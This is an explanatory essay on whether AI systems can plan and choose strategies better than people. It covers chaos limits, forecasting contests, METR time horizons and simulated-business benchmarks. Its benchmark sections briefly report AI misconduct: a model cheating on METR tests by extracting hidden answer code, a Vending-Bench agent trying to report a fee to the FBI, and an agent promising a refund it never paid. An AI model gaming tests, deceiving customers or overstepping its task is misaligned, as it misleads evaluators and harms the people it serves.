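Critics also objected that if long horizons cancelled out ability, good strategists would do hardly any better than bad ones, and there would be little point in looking for business talent or military genius. Barak answered that such talent exists but depends heavily on circumstances. Steve Jobs made Apple a huge success but failed with another computer company, NeXT, and Abraham Lincoln might not have handled the Cold War as well as he handled the Civil War. But great mathematicians also fail at some problems, and that doesn't mean mathematical talent matters little.

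People also plan much further ahead than chimpanzees do, in the same chaotic world. Barak and Edelman explain this by saying that humans have crossed a threshold, after which progress came mostly from sharing knowledge. On their account, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on more. They compare this to computers, which can all run the same programs once they pass a certain level of complexity. But computers past that level still differ greatly in speed, so machines could still plan better than people. A pocket calculator from the 1980s and a modern data centre may both be able to run a program in theory, but the calculator may be far too slow to finish it in practice.

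### When a small lead is enough

Small improvements in prediction can also bring large rewards. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy can choose when to attack. A trader who predicts prices slightly better than everyone else can make a fortune. If two grocers want the same empty shop, the one who realises a week earlier that a tram stop is coming gets the lease.

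The formula for prediction time doesn't rule this out. It shows that each extra day of foresight is harder to gain than the last, but not how useful that day would be. In pinball, doubling the precision adds less than half a bounce of foresight, which could still decide a match between two otherwise equal players.

Barak and Edelman's condition matters a lot here because if the second grocer has the same forecasting software, she will learn about the tram stop on the same day. Barak and Edelman expect engineers to be able to extract useful short-term parts from any long-term system for people to use too. They also note that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so a person could follow reasoning she could never have produced.

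Their critics doubted that people with such tools would match a machine that plans for itself, because many short-term goals, such as those in computer security, are hard to specify. Barak answered that people already catalogue and score weaknesses in software, which makes the goal fairly clear. He is probably right about software, but nobody can write down precisely a goal for next month like "keep the regular customers happy while we change the shop". The owner has to use judgement to turn it into tasks for her tools, and that judgement may be the weakest part of the team.

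Barak and Edelman give a cautionary example from chess in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. Chess has exact rules and a clear goal, so business strategy may not follow the same course. But the example shows that people with good tools can outperform machines for years and then lose their advantage.

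### Steering instead of predicting

A planner often doesn't need to predict a chaotic system because it can steer the system instead. AI Impacts points out that skilled pinball players avoid the bumpers. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. They can play far longer than 12 bounces because they rarely let the ball go where they can't predict its path.

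Even a very unstable system may be easy to hold in place. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings so erratically that nobody can predict its motion for long. But rapid vibration can keep it standing upright, and then its position next week is easy to predict.

Frequent corrections have a similar effect. If a planner measures the system and corrects it after every interval τ (tau), the error grows only to E₀ × e^(λτ) before the next correction, however many years the plan lasts. If errors double daily, a daily correction keeps them within twice their starting size. This is why the grocer can run a shop for thirty years by replanning, without being able to predict any particular month.

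Steering requires actions that are strong and quick enough. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust their efforts every day as new uncertainties grew. Nobody can push a hurricane back out to sea. Steering also fails when a single decision, such as signing a lease or building a dam, fixes the course for years, so those decisions still depend on long-range judgement.

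Machines should be good at steering, because they can check every till and fridge every minute and react immediately. But each correction is a short-term job that a human manager could give to short-term AI, so this doesn't refute Barak and Edelman. Steering makes chaos much less of an obstacle to long projects, but it may help a person assisted by AI as much as it helps a machine working alone.

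### Predicting individual lives

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the weather, even though they can't solve them exactly. Nobody has such equations for how a family's life unfolds, which may be part of why the 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge, the contest Sunstein cites, did so badly.

Sunstein, as summarised in The Regulatory Review, describes two kinds of obstacle to prediction. Some outcomes, such as a coin toss, depend on too many small influences to measure. Others come from systems whose parts keep affecting each other. For example, whether two people fall in love may depend on their childhoods and that morning's weather, and each person also responds to what the other does.

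The challenge is fairly good evidence that no existing method could have predicted much from the data the teams had. All 160 teams failed, and careless mistakes are probably not the reason. But they all worked from the same records, so they could all have been missing the same facts. For example, if a father's new job mattered but nobody had recorded it, the teams could not have found it by analyzing the data.

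Missing data and chaos set very different limits on forecasting. In a chaotic system, measuring 1,000 times more precisely might extend a forecast by only a few days. When data is missing, one new fact can improve a forecast a lot, as it would have for the professor who misjudged Poland's reforms. Sunstein accepts that a machine that knew "everything about everything" might predict even very complex events, though he thinks nobody could collect so much data. A machine can't know everything, but it might know much more than the 160 teams did, and we can't tell from the challenge how much that would help.

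Planners also often need to predict totals rather than individual outcomes. Suppose each of 10,000 families has a 10% chance of eviction next year, independently of the others. Nobody can say which families will lose their homes, but about 1,000 will, and the true number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. A city can use that estimate to plan emergency housing. The estimate fails if the families' troubles share a cause, such as a recession, which could double the number of evictions. Sunstein says AI might be able to give accurate probability ranges even for complex systems, but he expects some of those ranges to stay too wide to be useful. The range for a recession's effects may well be one of them.

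### How close are people to the limit?

AI Impacts compares three games. Nearly everyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a machine can't do better. In chess, the best programs are far better than the best people. In pinball, nobody can predict the ball's path between the bumpers for long, and better cameras would help only a little. Barak and Edelman are right that some parts of long-range planning are like pinball, and that a machine can't think its way past them. But this would cancel the machine's advantage only if people could learn to do most of the rest perfectly, as they can with noughts and crosses.

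Barak and Edelman haven't shown that an unpredictable world cancels machines' advantage in planning. Chaos limits detailed prediction, but a planner can fall far short of that limit. A person without instruments can't predict a pinball's path for anywhere near 12 bounces or the weather for anywhere near 10 days. AI Impacts thinks that Barak and Edelman have given a reason to expect a smaller gap between people and machines, but haven't shown that it is close to zero. This seems right, and the gap should be smallest where people already have good forecasting tools and the remaining uncertainty is noise.

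For most of what a company or a government does, nobody knows where the ceiling on prediction is. Scientists can estimate λ for a weather system by running the same simulation twice from slightly different starting states, but nobody can run a real economy twice. AI Impacts suspects that markets are partly chaotic. Traders complicate markets further by acting on the patterns they find, which can make those patterns disappear. A trader who discovered the ceiling for share prices might well move it by trading on that knowledge.

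## Do AI systems judge the future and choose strategies better than people?

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Planners depend on such forecasts, and they also have to choose between options. Researchers have now compared people and machines at both tasks, and machines have done much better at forecasting than at choosing.

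### Forecasting contests in 2026

In the Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus, people and AI systems give probabilities for the same current events. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won before. De Neufville argued in 2025 that AI forecasters couldn't compete with the best people, but a month before the contest result he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were now close to human performance. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but his change of mind is still interesting given his earlier scepticism.

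A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters. On 20 August the leading AI system had 661 points and the person in second place had 621. The size of the field can also mislead. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own AI systems ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that it also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions.

Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between ten professional forecasters and AI systems, which it calls bots. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky answers to the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast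 was the median of its members' forecasts.

The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave 80% to the right answer and the professionals gave 70%, the bots score about +13. If something happens that the bots gave 1% and the professionals gave 10%, the bots score about −230, which cancels the gains from 17 forecasts like the first. A forecaster who makes bold predictions therefore can't do well if some of them are badly wrong, even if most are right.

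| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that when the professionals gave the right answer a probability of 70%, the bots typically gave it about 57%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the −0.26 score, for questions from May to August. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time.

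The teams may still differ. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been somewhat worse than the professionals or slightly better. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Individual professionals still do better than most individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. The bots gain more from working as a team, up to a point. Wilson found that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 because the weaker ones lowered its score.

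People also put a lot of work into these bots. The spring winner ran several kinds of news search at once and combined repeated forecasts from language models. Metaculus's own bots, which gave a language model a news summary and a standard set of instructions, all finished outside the top ten. Those instructions included advice familiar to superforecasters, which was to give extra weight to the possibility that nothing changes.

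The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap between AI and elite human forecasters is also closing on that benchmark. But the benchmark's human forecasts date from 2024, so it tests the newest models less directly than a contest in which both sides answer the same new questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully beat trained people, particularly in teams. The prediction has narrowly held so far, since AI has nearly tied with a team of professionals but not beaten it. The Cup result is stronger evidence against it, but the Cup ranks individuals and covers much more than geopolitics. The same prediction would have far less support today, because the professionals' lead has almost disappeared in about a year.

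### Picking winners on Kickstarter

Forecasts are more useful to a planner when they help her choose where to put her money. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested predictions of which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The projects included a robot carpet cleaner and an app for finding basketball games. All of them launched after the AI models had finished training, and the researchers collected every prediction between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still running.

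The language models and the people worked from the same anonymous project summaries, which were about 500 words long and left out the money raised so far. Each of the 19 models made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders. The researchers then ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won. They also recruited 346 people with management experience through a survey website and gave each of them three comparisons. Three people with MBA training and backgrounds in fields such as investment banking and venture capital ranked all 30 projects on camera, without technology.

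The main measure was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 0 is no better than chance.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The paper's introduction gives the best investor's score as roughly 60% of pairs, but its results section gives 67%, which makes the gap smaller. The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and the comparison slightly favours the models because the best of 19 models had more chances to be lucky than the best of three people. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, without human forecasters, the correlations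 were lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were still among the strongest.

The managers did surprisingly well on another measure, but it depends too heavily on two projects to show much about anyone's skill. Their five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's five raised only 50% as much. Those two projects, a modular vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, raised about 78% of the top five's total, so a forecaster's score depended mostly on picking both.

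When Csaszar and colleagues combined the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which people check a machine's judgement and make it less accurate. This gives the grocer a reason to be careful about overruling a machine with a better record than hers. But the researchers only merged two finished rankings. They didn't let the investor read Gemini's reasoning and point out mistakes, as a sensible owner would.

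The test was also narrow. Real backers saw photographs and videos, while the forecasters read summaries that GPT-5 had written. The last campaign closed within a month, and the forecasters couldn't affect the outcomes. The models didn't have to invent anything, so the result doesn't answer Felin and Sako's objection that machines can't come up with a strategy like Airbnb's. Csaszar told Michigan Ross, in *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament*, that he wasn't claiming a "chess moment" for strategy.

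### Running a simulated company

Running a company for years and dealing with the results of earlier decisions is harder than ranking other people's projects. *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether AI can do it. The test ran from February to July 2024 and put OpenAI's GPT-4o in charge of a simulated car company. The researchers' start-up had built the game, which used real data on American car sales and prices. Each round represented a year and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players had to maximise the company's market value and last as long as possible before a virtual board dismissed them.

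The 344 human players were students and senior executives at a South Asian bank. The researchers compared GPT-4o with four of them: the two best students and two executives. GPT-4o beat the top players on nearly every measure. It designed popular products, controlled costs and overtook the best student's market share and profit. But the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students.

After early successes, GPT-4o pushed for growth and profit, and then a sudden shock hit the market. The game included shocks like the Covid-19 pandemic, which shifted demand, pushed down prices and strained supplies. The best students could adapt because they had avoided rigid contracts, kept little stock and grown cautiously. The executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o and, like it, lost their jobs sooner than the students.

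A player can lead for most of the game and still have the worse strategy. Suppose an aggressive company grows by 20% a year but has a 10% chance each year of a shock that destroys it, while a cautious company grows by 10% a year and survives every shock. In a typical year the aggressive company looks better because it grows faster. But it has a 35% chance of surviving ten years. If it does, it will be 6.2 times its starting size, so its average size after ten years, counting the cases where it is destroyed as zero, is about 2.2 times its starting size. The cautious company ends up 2.6 times as large as it began.

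GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and four people are too few for a general comparison, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind, in which 34 language models played a business-school game about a battery company. Over eight periods, the player divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of the revenue at the start, and a new one that brings in the rest. The researchers hid identifying details in case the models had read about the game, and compared the models' scores with those of 249 MBA students who had played it in earlier years.

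Models improved for a while and then got worse. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, and several other models from late 2024 and early 2025 also beat the students' average. But stronger models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. They earned high profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one.

This looks like GPT-4o's mistake again, though the scoring also affects the result. The overall score combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. A board that cared only about profit over those eight periods might have been happy with GPT-5. But neglecting its next product will probably hurt a company after the game ends, and a long-horizon planner should notice that.

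Allen and McDonald suggest that developers may have optimised the later models for other tests, such as coding and science, at the expense of this kind of judgement. Their results at least show that a model can improve at those tests without improving at strategy. The newest models they tested are about a year old, so the decline may not have continued. The models were compared with an average student, who is much easier to beat than a chief executive who has managed a company through such a change.

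### Judging ideas nobody has tried

A planner often has to choose between proposals before anyone can know how they will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of choice by asking them which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

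With 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would reach 60% about one time in 25, so the best model probably had some ability to judge proposals, but not much. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, and they did no better (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. A score slightly below 50% could easily be bad luck on a test this small. Still, the lack of improvement in models released months later is striking, given how quickly they were improving at forecasting.

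TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. Even people were expected to disagree with the chosen answers almost a quarter of the time. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI agents' research proposals with papers that researchers later published, instead of asking experts to judge the proposals. The agents read the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The benchmark then measured how closely these matched papers that researchers published in the same areas in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching those papers, though the agents were better at finding the general directions that researchers were working on than at turning them into the specific approaches that researchers chose.

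But researchers also follow fashions, and agents with better ideas than the ones people pursued would score low on the benchmark. A fairer test would be to carry out some of the proposals that people ignored and see how they turned out, though this would cost far more than comparing texts.

### From forecasts to plans

All the forecasting contests have short horizons. Questions in Metaculus's spring round opened from 7 January and were due to be settled by the end of May, so nobody had to look more than five months ahead. Typical examples were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a reason to say this, but it is right about the questions. The grocer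 can't infer from a tie at four months whether a person or a machine would judge her street better over a three-year lease.

The contests also don't test how well a forecaster revises a long plan. Metaculus doesn't require bots to update their forecasts in its usual bot tournaments, whereas the grocer has to keep changing hers as she learns new facts. The organisers also supply the questions and explain exactly how they will judge the answers, but in a shop, much of the skill lies in thinking of the question. Mona, the AI manager of the Stockholm café, bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove because nobody had asked it how likely it was that the kitchen could boil them. If someone had, it would probably have given a sensible answer.

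Predicting an event is also different from predicting the effect of one's own actions. Suppose that 90% of the shops that offer big discounts are already in trouble, compared with 10% of the shops that don't. Suppose also that discounts help both kinds of shop to survive:

| | Failure rate, shops in trouble | Failure rate, healthy shops | Failure rate, all shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big discounts | 70% | 5% | 63.5% |
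| No big discounts | 80% | 10% | 17% |

Big discounts can be a sign that a shop will fail even when they help it survive. A forecaster who knows only about the discounts should predict failure, but an owner who avoids discounts for that reason makes her shop more likely to fail. She needs to know what discounts cause, not just what usually accompanies them. A program could therefore win forecasting contests by predicting from such correlations and still give her bad advice.

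Contests can't easily test how well people or AI systems choose strategies, because they can score only what happened. A grocer who opens a shop can't compare the result with what a different strategy would have produced. Rivals make the comparison harder, since they may cut their prices because she opened. Csaszar and colleagues say their Kickstarter test leaves out competitors' reactions and a company's ability to carry out a plan, among other things.

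Simulated companies do test the effects of a player's own decisions, and researchers can run them hundreds of times. But a player may succeed by learning how the game works instead of how a market works. With real companies, it is hard to get enough results. Metaculus's spring scores varied so much from question to question that it would have needed about 830 shared questions, instead of 99, to confirm a lead of 1.25 points. If a hundred companies each tried one three-year strategy at a time, they would need about 25 years to produce 830 results, and the AI systems that chose the first strategies would be out of date by then.

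## How long can AI agents pursue a goal before they fail?

A good forecaster can still be a poor manager, because a manager makes hundreds of decisions in a row and has to deal with the results of each one. Researchers have measured how long AI agents can keep this up, using software tasks that take people hours or days and simulated businesses that run for years.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

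To measure an AI system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR first pays people to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR compares its success rate with the human times and fits a curve of this form:

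chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^s)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, T is the 50% time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If T is two hours and s is 1, the agent has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task.

An AI agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR tested it in 2025. It always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt therefore helps less than the 50% average suggests. If every task had a 50% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the success rate to 75%. If it helps only with the tasks with mixed results, the rate rises to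 about 58%. In either case, someone still has to recognise which attempt worked.

The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 test set of 228 tasks. METR thought that 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. It reported a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a margin of error from under 3 hours to over 12. The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's rose by 55% when METR changed the test set.

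Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated, so METR couldn't give a single figure.

### From one hour to 27

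In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

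The new tasks were necessary because METR had warned in May that its older ones couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model that solves nearly every task in a test could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200 hours.

However, the same proportional increase in task length doesn't always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looked.

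### When nobody can check the answer quickly

METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a much lower level.

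One likely cause is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check an answer immediately, as it can in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for recent accelerations in AI abilities and found them mainly in programming and mathematics.

Real work is also messier than METR's tests. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours. That puts their 50% horizon on this work at about three hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the lengths of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI saw internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

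Those ratios are rough because they mix different tasks and definitions of success, and because Naam extrapolated one side of each. But the direction is plausible. METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer can do them from the instructions, while employees often need to know what a colleague said last month. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which ranked highest in its index of general ability.

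### How small risks add up

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time and a 69-step task about half the time. A task can have at most 22 steps if the agent needs an 80% chance of completing it, and only one step if it needs a 99% chance.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance:

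chance of success = 0.5^(t / T)

Under Ord's rule, an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task 0.32 times as long as T, its 50% time horizon, and a 99% chance of completing one 0.0145 times as long. The middle column of this table applies the rule to a 27-hour horizon.

| Success rate wanted | Longest task under Ord's rule | Longest task if success falls as GPT-5's did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
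| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 30 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3. METR's actual figures were 25 and 20 minutes, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Both models were therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies.

The thirds in GPT-5's results suggest why. A model can't do some tasks at all, including some short ones, and has almost no trouble with others, however long they are. A single failure rate can't describe this mixture, which also makes Ord's rule too pessimistic about long tasks. The rule gives GPT-5 a 6% chance of completing a task of about nine hours, but a METR-style curve fitted to GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons gives 24%.

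The last column of the table uses that curve. It assumes that the newest models' success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does, which may be wrong, and its bottom row is a long extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Still, both columns show that a company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred should expect to leave an agent unchecked only on tasks that take minutes, even if the agent often succeeds at tasks that take days.

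An agent's mistakes also vary from one attempt to the next. Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had got wrong (Kelly et al., *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly on every repeat and on close variants of the same question. Their scores would barely have changed if they had always failed on the same few questions. Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those errors than with errors on text.

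Long tasks give such slips many chances to do damage. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 technical tasks, such as repairing a broken program for a robot, and awarded marks for partial progress. A pass required at least 95% of the marks. xAI's Grok 4.5 did best, passing 13 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 passed seven each. Across all the models, 50 runs passed and another 90 earned between 75% and 95% of the marks, though almost finished work may be hard to use.

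The agents had only 90 minutes per task, and many ran out of time. Li and colleagues also adjusted the tasks until they were difficult for another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and they tested none of the leading models from late 2026. So we can't infer from the low scores how long today's agents could last with more time, but the scores show how often an agent does most of a job and fails to complete it.

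### A million steps without a mistake

Errors compound only if nobody catches them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed a task of more than a million steps without an error. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, the puzzle that Futuhi and Sturtevant's small networks also solved. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that would almost certainly have gone wrong early on its own.

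MAKER treats every move as a separate job:

1. It gives a fresh copy of the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the puzzle, and asks for only the next move.
2. It throws away answers that are unusually long or in the wrong format, because these are often signs of confused reasoning.
3. It keeps asking new copies until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It makes that move and starts again from the new position.

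Suppose one answer in 500 is wrong and the wrong answers always agree, which is the worst case. The chance that the wrong answer is the first to lead by three votes is 1 / (1 + 499^3), or about one in 124 million. Over 1,048,575 moves, the chance of any mistake is under 1%. A single copy with the same error rate would have an even chance of failing within about 350 moves.

Voting needs at least three answers per move, so the whole puzzle takes more than three million answers. That is a lot of computation, but it is manageable because the number of extra votes needed per move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Without voting, the chance of success shrinks exponentially as the number of moves grows.

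The puzzle made this unusually easy. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each position had exactly one correct next move under that strategy, and a short description of the disks gave the model all the information it needed. The copies' mistakes were also mostly independent. If they had all misapplied a rule in the same way, they would have voted for the same wrong move.

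Much of the work of running a business doesn't meet these conditions. A program can check whether an invoice adds up, and ten copies of an agent can vote on which supplier's quote is cheapest. But ten copies of Mona would probably all have voted to buy the eggs, so checking the café's kitchen would have helped more than adding votes.

MAKER also shows that the software around a model can matter more than the model. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better *harness*, their term for the software that runs the model's tools, stores its notes and recovers from its errors. A horizon therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness.

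### Running a vending machine and a start-up

Researchers put agents in charge of simulated businesses to study decisions that nobody can check right away. Andon Labs, the company behind the shops that Luna and Mona manage, began with a vending machine. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500 and had it order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the game played for five hours and finished with $844.

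But the agents were erratic. In one run, the agent decided to close the business, then tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The agents repeated themselves, invented facts and rarely recovered once they had gone wrong. More memory didn't fix this, which suggests that they lost track of the business for some other reason.

Vending-Bench 2, a harder version from late 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned its $500 into about $8,000. It did not break down as earlier agents had, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. It also saved money dishonestly by promising a customer a refund and then not paying it. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so the score is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

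Mistakes in a vending business show up quickly, since a price that is too high reduces the next day's sales. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test decisions whose consequences take longer to appear. Twelve models each ran a simulated start-up for a year, starting with $200,000. The agent chooses jobs from clients, assigns employees to them and pays wages every month. Every completed job raises wages, but repeated work for the same client builds trust, which makes that client's later jobs easier.

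About a third of the jobs came from dishonest clients, who offered good money and then demanded far more work than agreed. The agent could identify these clients only by noticing that their jobs kept failing. It could see only its last 20 turns, so it had to write their names in its notes.

Only three models finished with more than $1 million on average: Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4. Seven of the other nine, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, ended with less than they started with. Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. Half of the models accepted those clients' jobs more often than random choice would have, and in two-thirds of the runs the models wrote no notes about avoiding anyone.

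The agents that used their notes most did best, and using notes is a much simpler skill than strategy. He et al. compared the models with a simple program that always took the best-paid job, not with people, so their results can't show whether people would have done better. They tested models from early 2026, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

### Twenty seasons in charge of a football club

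*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lasts much longer and includes human players. It has 15 models run an imaginary football club for 20 simulated years, in a league of 16 clubs that all start with the same budget. The game stops between 340 and 400 times for the manager to trade players, negotiate contracts, pick teams or invest in training young players, which takes years to bring results.

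A manager only ever sees scouts' biased estimates of a player's ability. Sellers raise their secret minimum price after a rejected bid. The board can fire a manager for bad results or bad finances. The models start each decision with no memory except a notebook they write. The final score combines trophies, the growth in the club's worth and the value of its players.

Wang and colleagues ran each model three times against clubs controlled by simple programs. They then put all 15 models and a hand-written program into one league.

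| Manager | Score against programmed clubs | Score in the shared league |
|---|---|---|
| Program that can see hidden abilities and prices | 95.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 | 76.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2 | 52.1 |
| Best human | 74.6 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.6 | 0.2 |
| Second-best human | 60.0 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 | 0.8 |
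| Hand-written program | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| Other four humans | −3.8 to 5.4 | – |

All the models kept their clubs going for the full 20 years against the programmed opponents, but only two of the six people did. The board fired the other four between years 8 and 13, after they had used up their second chances. The best person scored about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the third-weakest model.

This is good evidence that the strongest models beat beginners at managing this club. It is weaker evidence about experienced managers, since none of the people had played before and each played only once. They also worked fast. The second-best player made 398 stops in four hours, about 36 seconds each, while the best took ten hours. A person who treated the club as a job might do far better. Wang and colleagues noticed that the people were good at some things the models did badly, such as making firm rules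 and changing a policy that was failing.

The models' worst fault was bad bidding. The program that could see hidden prices needed one offer per signing, but the typical model needed 30, and even Fable 5 needed nine. After 20 years and hundreds of rejections, no model had learned what sellers would accept.

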